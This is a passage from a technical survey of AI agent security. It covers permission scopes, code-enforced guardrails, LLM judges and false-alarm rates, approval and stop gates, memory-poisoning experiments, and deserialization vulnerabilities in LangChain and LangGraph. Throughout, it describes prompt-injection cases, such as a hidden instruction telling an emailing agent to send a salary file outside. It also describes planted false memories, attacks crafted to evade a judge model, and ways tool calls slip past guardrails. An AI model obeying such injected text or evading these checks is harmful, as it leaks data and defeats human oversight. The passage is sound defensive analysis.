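These results are better evidence of where checks belong than of which framework is safest. gpt-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may resist more of the instructions. But a better model would not have prevented the failure in the experiment with the changed path, because the agent did what its user had asked and the fault was in the file check. The paper gives one verdict per framework instead of a success rate, so AutoGen's better result in the first row could be chance. The researchers also wrote some of the protections as application code, so a developer who installs one of these frameworks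 may not get all the protections that were tested.

### Permission for each tool does not cover every combination

An agent may need one tool to read confidential files and another to send email. Each permission may be reasonable, but together they let the agent send confidential files to anyone. A system that judges each call separately will approve the read and then the email, since neither breaks a rule.

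Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, deals with this by keeping a record of what the agent has already done in a session. The permissions, or "scope", have four parts:

*S = (R, A, D, X)*

*R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* a list of pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. If *X* contains the pair "read confidential file, send external email", an agent that has done one can no longer do the other. When an agent delegates work, the system combines its scope with that of the receiving agent's role:

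*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

The receiving agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition in either scope applies to it. Delegation therefore cannot add a permission or remove a prohibition.

Muruaga tested the system without relying on the model's judgement by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run. Attempts to steal data or money succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the setting, and in none with it. On a separate benchmark, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The protection therefore depends on someone listing every dangerous pair in advance. The record also covers only one session, so the system cannot connect a file read in one session with an email sent in another.

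The protection reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on users' tasks by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

The emailing agent's job is to read a confidential report and send an email, so it can't work if the system forbids that pair of actions. Muruaga allows a task declared in advance to lift the prohibition, but then the rule about pairs no longer protects the report. The protection has to come from limits on which file the agent reads and who receives the email.

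Permitted actions can also reveal information when combined. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that works out someone's personal relationships from their calendar, location, email and contacts, though no single source discloses them. They consider limiting this kind of inference one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

### Why an early check can be out of date

The changed path in Lazer and colleagues' experiment is an example of a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which software checks something, the thing changes, and the software acts on the old result. The fix is to check the file the software actually opens, at the moment it opens it.

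Permissions can go out of date in the same way. An employee might approve an email at noon, and then someone might edit the draft or the employee might cancel the task, but the agent's credential may remain valid for hours. Surapani and colleagues point out that shorter-lived credentials are only a partial answer because they can expire in the middle of a long job. They add that people who are constantly asked to renew credentials tend to grant broad permissions to stop the requests.

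A more precise approach ties an approval to the exact action and the data behind it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which a user's confirmation covers one call with specific arguments, applies only to the current version of the data, and works once. LeanGuard also records each call before running it, so if a mail server does not reply, the agent cannot resend the email under the same confirmation.

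Agents that work in parallel create another version of the problem. One could request a confidential file while another asks to send an external email, and the system might approve both before recording either. Muruaga's guarantee therefore holds only if the system decides on one action at a time.

### A permission for one task

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a permission that software can check and that covers a single task. It sets out the allowed operations, files or other objects, recipients and time window, and how far the agent may delegate. For the emailing agent, it could look like this:

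| Part of the permission | Setting |
|---|---|
| Read | The quarterly report, in the version the employee selected |
| Send | One email to the finance team's address, with no attachments |
| Expiry | When the email has gone out, or at 6 p.m. |
| Delegation | A summarising agent may receive only the right to read, and a mailing agent only the right to send |

Suppose the report contains a hidden instruction to open the salary file and send it to an outside address. The model might follow the instruction and request the file, but the software would refuse because the permission is for a different file. It would also block any email to the outside address. The agent could still email the finance team, but only once, because it is allowed a single message. The software can enforce these limits without recognising the hidden text as an attack.

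The permission would not protect the content of the summary. If the model followed a hidden instruction to change the profit figure, the agent could still send the false figure to the permitted recipients.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the permission rules should come from a model's output, since text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rules. This requirement is easy to meet if the employee picks the file and the recipient from a form, but harder if the employee types "send the summary to finance", because someone or something has to turn "finance" into an address. A reasonable compromise would be to have a model draft the permission before it reads the report and have the employee confirm it, though this breaks Mellafe Zuvic's requirement and relies on the employee to read the draft.

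The software also has to enforce the permission somewhere. A check close to the model has access to the task, but a tool call that takes another route bypasses it. A check at the mail server is harder to bypass, but it often receives only the agent's credential, not the employee's request. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several levels. In this example, a gateway in front of the mail server could receive the permission along with the call and compare the two.

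### How well fixed rules work

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, use the term "symbolic guardrails" for rules that ordinary code enforces, as opposed to guardrails that rely on another model's output. They reviewed 126 requirements for three kinds of agent: an airline customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed complicated methods, such as tracking how information moves through the system. Most of the others needed a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

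The share varied from 17 of 18 requirements for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so they may not match what a hospital would ask for. Hong and colleagues could do this only for benchmarks with clearly stated rules, and they found just seven among the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed.

When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. With the guardrails on, no runs did, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined a violation and blocked it. The effect on the agents' usefulness is more informative, and Sankar and colleagues' tests of LeanGuard provide a comparison.

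| Test | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o (Hong and colleagues) | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 (Hong and colleagues) | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 (Hong and colleagues) | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 (Hong and colleagues) | 59% | 67% |
| Customer service, five Qwen models (Sankar and colleagues) | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Seven fields with read-only permissions, five Qwen models (Sankar and colleagues) | 53.1% | 12.5% |

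The gains for the car assistant and medical records are statistically significant, but the airline test had only 50 tasks, so its gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents improved because refusals came with an explanation, so the agent could try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. LeanGuard's results partly fit this. When it refused calls without explanation, task completion fell significantly, to 68.9%. When it explained its refusals, the drop in completion was no longer statistically significant, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

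LeanGuard uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its rules can refer to past events. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only if the written policy does. The proof cannot show that the policy itself is right. A language model drafted the customer service rules, and the researchers then corrected them by hand.

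In the customer service tests, agents without LeanGuard carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed stored data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard, they carried out none. The 2% of conversations affected is far below Hong and colleagues' 20% to 78%, but they counted any run in which a call would have failed a check, including some where the agent lacked the information the check needed.

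The last row of the table shows how much legitimate work a crude permission can block. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of injection through outside content from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read, so LeanGuard also blocked the bookings, payments and other changes that honest users wanted. In telecoms, where the harmless tasks rarely required a change, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the agents were as useful as before. A read-only permission would make the emailing agent useless, since it could never send the summary. A permission to send one email to one address should block much less legitimate work, but these tests did not measure that.

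Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that fixed rules cannot enforce: those about tone, those against making things up, some that prescribe the order of a conversation, and those that need common sense. For example, an airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but what counts as asking is hard to define in code. A developer can use a cruder rule, such as requiring the customer to say the exact word "compensation", or leave the judgement to a model and accept some mistakes.

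Checks on tool calls also miss harm in the text of the agent's replies. With LeanGuard, 30.2% of customer service and travel attacks that targeted this text still succeeded, compared with 41.0% without it.

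## What guardrails, approval gates and stop commands cover

Like permission checks, the guardrails and approval gates that frameworks provide only help if the tool call reaches them. Many check only some messages or run only for some agents and tools, so a developer can switch on a guardrail and still have an agent that sends email without any check.

### What each framework inspects

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes three kinds of guardrail in the Agents SDK. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the function tools to which the developer attaches them. If a summarising agent hands its work to a mailing agent, an input guardrail on the mailing agent never runs, because that agent isn't first. OpenAI advises developers who want to cover every custom tool call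 to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect, which here is the email tool. Approval gates cover more, since they pause the run even when the tool that needs approval belongs to an agent deeper in the workflow.

In the JavaScript version of the SDK, input guardrails start at the same time as the agent by default, which saves time. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run a tool by the time a guardrail is triggered. The guardrail then stops the run, but it can't undo what the tool has done, such as sending an email. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. Tool guardrails in this version also don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches, which are among the more powerful tools an agent can have.

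LangChain's guardrails are middleware that the developer adds. According to LangChain's *Guardrails*, the ready-made filter for personal data checks user messages by default, but not the model's replies or the results of tools. The quarterly report reaches the model as a tool result, so the filter would miss a customer's card number in it unless the developer changed the setting. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes an add-on that covers more of the loop, with checks before and after every model call, including the calls between tool steps.

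LangChain's approval gate compares each tool call with a policy the developer sets. A reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback or, for some tools, answer it directly. When several calls are waiting, each needs its own decision, and by default the decisions must be in the same order as the calls. An application that mixed up the order could approve the wrong call.

Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* lists three places where a developer can add checks in Agent Framework: around a whole agent run, around each function call and around each call to the model. A check on the email's recipient would go around the function call, and in Microsoft's tutorial the developer adds that kind of check explicitly. Microsoft says middleware attached to the agent wraps every run, while middleware passed to a single run covers only that run, so a developer using the second option would have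 to remember to include it each time.

CrewAI has a more basic gap. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that version 1.15.1 lets people review an action only after it has happened, so a reviewer would see the email after the finance team had received it.

A check can also break, for example because the model behind it returns nonsense. LangChain's sample safety check has a second model judge the agent's final answer and replaces the answer only if the verdict contains the word "UNSAFE". An empty or garbled verdict lets the answer through. This is only sample code, but developers may copy it. Requiring a verdict of exactly "SAFE" would be safer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning the action does not go ahead if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The same advice makes sense for any action that is hard to undo.

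### Checking content and checking actions

LangChain's sample check runs on the final answer, after the agent has finished using its tools, so it can keep harmful text from the user but can't stop an email the agent has already sent. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) separates content safety, which concerns harmful text, from execution safety, which concerns unauthorised tool calls. For example, an agent might write "I'll send the summary now" and address the email to a stranger. A content filter would pass that sentence, but a check on the tool call could catch the wrong address. A check on the address alone would let through a summary full of confidential salaries, so the agent needs both.

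*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much checks on tool calls help. Its benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, contains 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, a tool returns difficult output, such as an error, incomplete data or text with a hidden instruction. The researchers added three checks to the LlamaIndex framework, for wrong arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant calls. When a check found a problem, the agent received an explanation and could retry up to twice. If the problem remained, the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

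Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 tasks without the checks. With them, it passed 30 of those 151 (19.9%) but failed two of the 429 it had previously passed (0.5%). Across six models, the checks raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the system prompt did worse than the checks for every model, changing scores by -0.3 to +5.5 points.

Four fifths of Opus's failures remained, and many of the benchmark's failures did not involve an attack. For example, an agent might create a calendar event without first looking for conflicts. Missing tool calls like this made up roughly half of the failures for the strongest models. A check that runs when the agent proposes a call won't run if the agent proposes none, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

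The results are therefore better evidence of reliability than of resistance to attackers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks, ran the checks and graded the results, so the checks may have steered agents towards answers that the same model would mark as correct. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, whose agent platform was one of the three they compared, along with LangChain and LlamaIndex. The choice of platform changed each model's average score by less than 4 points.

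### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Ge tested a check aimed more directly at attacks. A second model receives the user's original task and the proposed tool call, and outputs "ALLOW" or "BLOCK". In a test in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini in this role blocked 93.0% of the calls that came from prompt injection or poisoned documents, and 3.2% of the legitimate calls.

These figures look good, but about half of the calls in that test were attacks. Ge also considers a setting in which only 1% are. That figure is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between companies. With 10,000 calls, the results would be:

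| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Legitimate calls | 317 | 9,583 | 9,900 |
| All calls | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Only 93 of the 410 blocked calls are attacks, so the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 22.7%. More than three in four alarms are false. In general,

*precision = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))*

where *d* is the share of attacks that the judge blocks, *f* is the share of legitimate calls that it blocks, and *p* is the share of all calls that are attacks. When *p* is small, even a low *f* produces many false alarms because there are so many legitimate calls.

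Catching more attacks would barely improve the judge's precision. If it blocked all 100 attacks and the same 317 legitimate calls, its precision would be 24%. Cutting false alarms by 90% while catching as many attacks as it does now would raise precision to about 75%. In the English version of Ge's test, the judge caught slightly more attacks (95.4%) but blocked 12.3% of legitimate calls, and its precision at 1% prevalence would be only 7.3%.

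Ge also simulated a two-stage system for the Chinese test, in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed only the calls that a smaller model had blocked. Precision at 1% prevalence rose to 32.8%, but the system missed 8.1% of attacks instead of 7.0%, and the median check took about 2.8 seconds instead of one.

Whether 22.7% is acceptable depends on what happens to a blocked call. If the software cancels it, 317 legitimate actions fail for every 93 attacks stopped. If a person reviews it, reviewers check only 410 of every 10,000 calls, and nearly one in four of those is a real attack. This usefully reduces their work, provided they don't get so used to false alarms that they approve everything.

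The judge would probably miss more than seven attacks if the attacker knew about it. When Ge wrote 30 attacks to evade the judge, GPT-4o-mini caught only half. GPT-4o-mini had also generated the main test, so its results there may overstate how well it performs. Ge concludes that a judge should not be the only barrier. Fixed permission rules are better wherever a rule can settle the question.

### Four guarantees behind a pause or a stop

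Sending doubtful calls to a person only works if the person's decision controls what happens. Khan sets out four guarantees that an operator needs:

1. Nothing that requires approval happens while the decision is pending.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. An approved action happens at most once.
4. Nothing further happens after the operator has been told that the run has stopped.

Khan defines an action as happening when the tool can no longer take it back. For the emailing agent, this is when it hands the message over for delivery, not when it drafts it. The guarantees also don't depend on how long a decision takes, so they should hold whether the approver answers in ten seconds or the next morning.

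Khan argues that the names and documentation of approval gates and stop commands imply these guarantees, although the maintainers have not formally promised them. In July 2026, Khan reported that none of six widely used frameworks provided all of the guarantees.

### One gate outside the framework

Khan's fix, SoundGate, leaves the frameworks unchanged. It is a small separate program that every tool must query before taking any action with an outside effect. The request identifies the run and the action, and indicates whether the action needs approval. The tool proceeds only if SoundGate returns "release".

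The gate checks, in order, whether someone has stopped the run, whether it has already released this action, and whether someone has rejected the action. If any of these is true, it refuses the action. Otherwise, it releases the action if no approval is needed, or holds it until someone decides. For the emailing agent, the gate would hold the summary email until the employee decided. If the employee approved the email, the gate would release it once and refuse any repeat. If the employee rejected the email or stopped the run before its release, the gate would refuse every request to send it.

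The third guarantee depends on a stable label for each action, such as "send the third-quarter summary to finance". If the developer's code made a new label for every attempt, the gate could not recognise a repeat. If two different emails shared a label, the gate would refuse the second, which is inconvenient but at least visible. The gate also requires a cryptographic code with each decision, which prevents an outsider who can reach the gate from forging an approval, but doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the approver's account.

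With SoundGate in place, Khan found none of the earlier violations in any of the six frameworks. Computer-checked proofs show that a model of the gate's decision logic keeps the guarantees, and the running program matched that model in 12 million randomised operations. The proofs do not cover the network connection or the operating system. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so an independent trial would be useful.

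The approval gate itself adds little delay. Khan ran 20 simulated customer-service conversations with GPT-4o in which the gate approved every change automatically. The median request took 1.1 milliseconds, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds, and the gate refused none of the 20 legitimate changes. Eight conversations had different results than they did without the gate, five worse and three better, which Khan attributes to random variation in the models. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a modest loss of usefulness. The timing also excludes human approval, which would usually take far longer than a millisecond.

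If the gate saves each decision to disk before responding, so that the record survives a crash, a request takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. That delay would hardly matter when sending an email, but it could matter for a fast local operation.

Making sure that the gate covers everything takes more work. Connecting a Python tool to it takes only 22 lines of code, but the developer has to find every tool that can affect the outside world. If the developer forgets to connect a second tool that can reach the mail server, the emailing agent can use it to send messages without approval. Khan provides a program that searches the code for such omissions, but it can miss calls inside other people's packages.

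Rules in the operating system offer stronger protection. Khan used Linux features to let a tool's process contact only the gate. If the developer forgets to route a tool through the gate, the tool fails with an error instead of quietly sending an email, so the developer is likely to notice. Something with network access, such as a proxy, still has to deliver the messages the gate releases. Network rules also don't cover shared files or direct communication between programs on the same machine, which need their own restrictions, such as a sandbox.

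The tools must also block actions when they can't reach the gate. Khan tested this by killing the gate during a run, and the next action did not happen. An outage therefore stops the agent's outside work, which is sensible for payments and emails but may be too strict for trivial actions. Operators can have software reject requests after a deadline so that they don't wait forever.

The gate does not check whether an action is wise, so it will release a false summary if the employee approves it. It also can't recall a message after releasing it. Khan's fourth guarantee covers only outside effects, so after a stop command the agent may keep reading files for a while, though it can no longer send what it finds.

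## Saved state as a source of untrusted instructions and objects

An approval gate controls what an agent does next, but the agent also works from information the framework saved earlier. The framework may treat this information as trusted when reloading it, even if some of it came from an untrusted outside document.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the framework stores the conversation history and sends it again each time. The framework also stores facts and preferences in long-term memory for later sessions. It searches this memory for records related to the current question and adds the best matches to the model's input. Checkpoints save a run's state so that it can resume after a crash or a wait for approval. LangGraph saves a checkpoint at each step, according to the security company Check Point.

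The danger depends on what reads the saved data. Conversation history and memories reach the model as text, so a false record, such as a wrong address for the finance team in the emailing agent's memory, can mislead the model into making a bad tool call. Ordinary code reads checkpoints and rebuilds program objects from them, so a hostile checkpoint can make that code run something harmful before the model receives any input. Someone who could write to the agent's checkpoints might therefore take over the server.

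### False claims in memory

Two of Lazer and colleagues' twelve experiments tested false claims, again with gpt-4o-mini in all four frameworks. In the session experiment, they added made-up claims about twelve operational subjects to the conversation history, presenting them as a recap, a handover note, an emergency or a review of a past incident. They asked questions and counted how many answers repeated the false claim. In the long-term experiment, they stored 72 false records among 84 true ones and asked each framework 228 questions in each of three repetitions.

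| Framework | False claims repeated, session | Accuracy without false claims, session | False claims repeated, long-term | Accuracy without false claims, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

No agent produced the false claims in control sessions that left them out, so the planted text caused agents to make them. The effect lasted over three consecutive questions, with agents repeating the claims 60% to 65% of the time in OpenClaw and 92% to 96% in LangGraph.

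Having an agent check its draft answer did not reliably help. The LangGraph and AutoGen agents had a step that checked or criticised the draft, but they repeated false claims more often than the LangChain agent, which had no such step. This is probably because the checker read the same history and had no independent source to compare it with. OpenClaw's agent also checked its drafts and did better, but it gave fewer correct answers in clean sessions too, so it may just have relied less on the history for both true and false facts.

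In the long-term experiment, the search found a false record for 82.3% of the relevant questions, and that record was usually the first or second result. This figure was identical in all four frameworks because they shared one search index. The agents repeated the false claim much less often, because retrieval and acceptance are separate steps. The search ranks records by how close their meaning is to the question and does not assess whether they are true. The model then reads the results, possibly alongside true records that contradict the false one, and writes an answer. If both rates cover the same questions, and the model repeats a claim only after the search has found it, then

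*share repeated = share retrieved × share of retrieved claims that the model repeats*

The model repeated more than half of the false claims it received, 59.9% with LangGraph and 54.8% with OpenClaw. For LangGraph, the full calculation is 82.3% × 59.9% = 49.3%.

These results do not show that long-term memory is safer than conversation history. Without false claims, the agents answered only 24.1% to 33.3% of questions correctly, so the memory system worked badly even when nobody attacked it. The false claims may have failed for the same reason that the true ones did. The long-term memory experiment also used a stricter threshold than the conversation history experiment for deciding that an answer matched a claim.

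The scoring makes these results somewhat less certain, because software judged each match by similarity of meaning, which can fail to distinguish two sentences that differ only in a number. Lazer and colleagues also report a "false poison rate" of 17.6% to 25.0% for long-term memory. The name suggests that this is the share of clean questions whose answers still resembled a false claim. If so, some of the 45.1% to 49.3% may not be due to the attack. The gaps between frameworks are too small to rank them, since AutoGen's result alone varied by about 7 points between repetitions.

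Both experiments began with the false claim already in place, so they don't measure how hard it is to plant one. At least one team has done so in a commercial product. The Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Its discoverers have disclosed the method, and it no longer works. The interviewee is more broadly concerned that agents reuse memories between tasks, sessions and sometimes users, so one false record can affect people who never saw the document it came from.

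As with hidden instructions in a report, permission checks here can block an email to a false address but not a false figure in the summary.

### How stored data becomes a live object

A running program holds its information in objects. An object combines data with a type, such as "date" or "email message", which determines what code the program can run on that data. Objects disappear when the program stops, so the program must convert them to text or bytes to save them. This conversion is called serialisation, and deserialisation reverses it.

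The simplest formats can hold only plain data: text, numbers, lists and named values. A program that loads such a file gets only plain data back, even if an attacker wrote the file. This is safe but inconvenient, because a developer who saved a date or a message gets back text and has to rebuild the object by hand.

Many formats save the name of each object's type along with its data. The loader finds the type with that name and runs its code to create the object. That code is harmless for a date, but for other types it may open a file, contact a server or read a password. An outsider who can influence the saved data can choose which of these types the loader creates and what inputs it gets. In the worst case, the loader accepts the name of any function in the programming language, and the outsider can run commands on the machine, which is a form of remote code execution.

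### LangChain and the data it had saved itself

In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in langchain-core, the package the rest of LangChain depends on. LangChain marks its own objects in saved data with a reserved label. If a user's data contained the same label, the saving functions failed to flag it as ordinary data, so LangChain treated the data as a genuine object when loading it. The flaw broke the assumption that an application can safely load anything it has saved.

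According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the most common attack route was through extra fields attached to a model's reply, which prompt injection can influence. Some older LangChain functions for streaming output and storing message history would save and reload these fields internally, so a developer could be exposed without calling the loader. The newer version of the main streaming function was not vulnerable.

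The flaw could expose secrets stored in environment variables, the settings that an operator gives a program when it starts. These secrets often include the keys for the model provider and the company's databases. An attacker could also create objects from three LangChain packages, and some of these objects make network calls or open files when created. An existing check blocked objects from any other package.

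NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the first safe ones. The maintainers repaired the saving functions and also changed three defaults in the loader:

- It creates only objects on an approved list, which by default covers those in langchain-core.
- It no longer fills in secrets from environment variables.
- It blocks templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run code.

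The new defaults matter more than the repair itself because they limit the damage from later mistakes of the same kind. Another such mistake, CVE-2026-44843, followed within five months. According to GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), some older functions still set the loader to accept every type on LangChain's full list. An application was exposed only if it accepted structured input from outsiders, did not reduce that input to a fixed form, kept the structure in LangChain's run data and used one of the affected functions.

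The loader could turn an outsider's data into a system message, which LangChain could then store in the chat history. In later turns, the model would receive the outsider's text labeled as coming from the developer. In response, the maintainers tightened the loader and deprecated three of the older functions.

### The LangGraph flaws, and which two fit together

LangGraph's checkpoint code had three flaws that people often discuss together.

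| Flaw | Assumption that failed | What an attacker needed | What it exposed | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Objects in a backup storage format were safe to rebuild | A way to get hostile data into a checkpoint | Code execution when the checkpoint loaded | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | The developer, not a user, chose the names of search fields | Control of those names, with checkpoints in SQLite | Arbitrary database queries | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
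| CVE-2026-28277 | Only the application could write checkpoints | Write access to stored checkpoints | Possible code execution when a checkpoint loaded | langgraph 1.0.10 |

CVE-2025-64439 is a remote code execution flaw in how LangGraph handles checkpoints. LangGraph normally saves them in msgpack, a compact binary format, but when msgpack could not encode some data, it switched to a version of JSON whose loader could call arbitrary functions. According to GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025), an application was exposed if it let untrusted data into its checkpoints and used the default serialiser. Many agents meet both conditions, since their checkpoints contain user messages and documents. The attacker did not need access to the database. The maintainers added a list of allowed types and deprecated saving checkpoints in the JSON format.

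LangGraph's cache could similarly fall back to Python's pickle format, which can also run code when loaded. However, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27794*, caching is off unless a developer enables it. Fallbacks deserve particular attention in an audit because ordinary tests may never trigger them.

CVE-2025-67644 is an SQL injection, a flaw in which software inserts an outsider's text into a database query and the text changes what the query does. LangGraph lets applications search past checkpoints by details such as the user's name. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025), the SQLite version of this search inserted field names into the query without checking them. Applications that let users supply only the search values were not affected.

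CVE-2026-28277 concerns the normal msgpack format, whose loader could also rebuild arbitrary Python objects. GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) rates it moderate because an attacker who can alter stored checkpoints has usually already caused a serious incident. The flaw makes that incident worse by letting an attacker with database access take control of the application and its credentials.

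Secondary accounts disagree about which of these flaws an attacker could combine, but the primary records point to CVE-2025-67644 and CVE-2026-28277. Porat, who found the combination at Check Point, names this pair in *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), and the advisories are consistent with this. To exploit the msgpack flaw, an attacker needs a way to supply hostile checkpoint data. The SQL injection provided one that did not require write access to the database, because an altered query could return the attacker's data as if it were a saved checkpoint. CVE-2025-64439 involved a different format, and its fix was already public when Porat reported the other two flaws on 19 November 2025.

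The combination threatened only deployments where the operator self-hosted LangGraph, stored checkpoints in SQLite and ran old versions of the packages, and where the application let users control the filter for searching past checkpoints. A similar flaw affected Redis, another storage system. LangChain's own hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Check Point warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so operators have to add their own.

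The December 2025 fix for the SQL injection stopped attackers from combining the two flaws, almost three months before the msgpack fix. This helps explain why the maintainers could write in March 2026 that they knew of no practical way to exploit the msgpack flaw in existing deployments. Severity ratings are also limited by their assumptions. The "moderate" rating assumed that write access was hard to get, which was not true for an application that still had the SQL injection.

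Installing the fixed version of LangGraph does not fully close the msgpack flaw either. Version 1.0.10 added a strict mode that blocks unknown types, but it is off by default. LangChain's reference pages confirm that without it, the loader logs a warning about an unregistered type and then loads it anyway. In *How to register type in langgraph*, on LangChain's forum, a developer called sog reports getting this warning with version 1.1.4, along with a notice that a future version would block such types. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), the official record for the identifier, misleadingly states that no patch is public.

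GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) described another problem with the JSON loader, which could lead to code execution if someone altered the stored checkpoints. Two weeks earlier, Porat's report of 11 June 2026 had stated that the JSON route does not lead to code execution.

### Why refusals and filters miss these flaws

Suppose the emailing agent has paused for approval, and someone has planted a malicious object in its checkpoint. When the employee approves the email, the application loads the checkpoint to resume the run, and the malicious code runs during loading. The model has not yet received any input, so it has nothing to refuse. Tool guardrails do not run either, because the agent has not proposed a tool call. The email itself was fine, so the employee could not have noticed anything wrong.

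Content filters are also unlikely to catch a malicious saved object. They check text for harmful meaning, but the dangerous part of the object is a type name, often in a metadata field that the filter never reads. In the LangChain flaw, the model's visible reply could be entirely harmless.

A filter is more likely to scan a false memory, because the memory reaches the model as text. But nothing in the wording of a sentence like "the finance team has a new address" shows that it is false.

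### Comparing the defences

**Data-only formats** are the most complete defense against hostile objects. The application stores plain values in a fixed structure and creates the objects itself, so the saved data cannot determine which types of object are created. According to the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-44843, applications that reduced incoming requests to plain text before calling LangChain were unlikely to be exposed, which supports this approach. Data-only formats require extra programming, especially for agents with complicated state. They also do not prevent false claims in the saved data or stop someone from relabeling a user's message as a developer's.

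**Lists of allowed types** are a compromise for developers who need richer objects. LangGraph's strict mode always accepts a small set of types, such as dates and file paths, and can derive most others from the developer's definition of the agent's state. But LangGraph may skip the check with only a warning if a storage add-on doesn't support the list, and a developer's custom loading code can bypass it. The list must also be short, since CVE-2026-44843 arose from one that was too broad.

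Strict lists can break working applications, which probably explains why LangGraph introduced its own gradually. A developer working on the automation company UiPath's LangChain integration complains in *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* that supplying a list turns on strict treatment for everything else. Types missing from the list then come back as plain dictionaries. Operators should first turn on strict mode in a test environment and resume some real saved runs to see what fails.

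**Integrity checks** detect changes to stored data. The application computes a short code from each checkpoint and a secret key, stores the code with the checkpoint, and verifies it before deserialising the checkpoint. An attacker who has access to the database but not the key cannot produce a valid code. This should stop direct tampering and the fake checkpoint in Porat's combination. It would not have stopped CVE-2025-68664 or CVE-2025-64439, because in both cases the application itself saved the attacker's data and would have given it a valid code. The code should also cover the run's identity and a sequence number, or an attacker could replace the current checkpoint with one saved before a rejection.

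Restricting who can write to the checkpoint store is simpler, and the LangGraph maintainers recommend it along with strict mode. Operators should do this in any case, but an attacker can still gain use of the application's own database access, as with the SQL injection.

The main defence against false memories is to label each record with its source, such as "the employee entered this" or "the agent read this in an outside document". Lazer and colleagues recommend keeping untrusted memories distinguishable from verified facts, but they did not test labels. If the label is only more text in the model's input, the model may ignore it. Labels should work better when ordinary code acts on them, for example by leaving out memories from outside documents when the agent is choosing a recipient. For important facts, it is better not to rely on memory. The emailing agent can look up the finance team's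 address in the company directory each time, which takes one extra query.

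## Code execution and isolation failures

A hostile checkpoint makes a framework run code that nobody meant it to run. Many frameworks also run code on purpose, because a program is often the easiest way to do a task. Suppose the employee in the running example wants the summary to include each region's growth rate. The model may make mistakes in long arithmetic, but it can write a short Python program to calculate the rates. The framework then runs the program and returns the result. CrewAI used to offer a tool for this, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has a plugin that sends the model's code to a cloud sandbox. Other frameworks run code that people write. Langflow, a popular open-source framework for building agent workflows, lets users add their own Python components, so its server has to accept code as input.

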